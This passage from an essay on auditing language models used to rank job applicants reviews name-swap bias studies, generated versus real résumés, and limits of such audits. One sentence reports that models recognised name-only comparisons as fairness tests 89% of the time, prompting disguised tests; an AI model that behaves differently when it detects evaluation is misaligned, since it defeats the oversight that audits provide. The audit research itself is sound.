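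This result is reassuring but limited. The planned comparisons were between races or between women and men, so opposite biases for Black women and Black men could have cancelled out. Being listed first also raised an applicant by about 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic one. When the four applications differed only in the names, the models always ranked them equal. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised tests, in which the applications also differed in quality.

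Generating more applications reduces sampling error, but it doesn't make them more realistic. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024 preprint) acknowledges that its résumés were probably simpler and more alike than real ones. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) used generated and real résumés and found that the real ones were less structured and covered a wider range of jobs. A language model may also favour applications written in its own style, so *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recommends scoring them with a different family of models from the one that wrote them.

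One compromise is to start with real people's data and vary race and gender. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. The eight language models they tested generally rated women and minority applicants moderately higher than men and white applicants.

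However, changing the name tests only whether the name affects the decision. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a model could ignore names and still penalise a group through other details. Models could often infer race and gender even after the researchers removed names and pronouns. In the imaginary company, every version of an application would have had the same career break, so this test would have missed the model's worst failure. Generated applications help detect a direct response to race or gender, but they can't replace a test on real applicants with a sound label.

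### Objections that no evaluation design can meet

Some groups will always be too small to pass an exact test. With an 85% standard, a group needs at least 19 members even if the model makes no mistakes on it. Kong's objection about unobserved characteristics also remains, however much data the auditor has. Talking to applicants makes the auditor less likely to overlook a group, but the auditor could still miss one.

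The work test measures what applicants can do now. It doesn't show whether some would have done better with fairer schooling, or how much the company should do to make up for that. Foulds and Pan would disagree with Corbett-Davies and Goel about this even if they all knew every applicant's true ability.

The audit also leaves out people who never applied, perhaps because the pay was too low or the office had no lift. The company could survey them, but it would still have to raise the pay or install a lift to remove those barriers. Some applicants may also object to any automatic rejection, however accurate, because they think a person should read their application, and the company can answer them only by deciding whether they are right.
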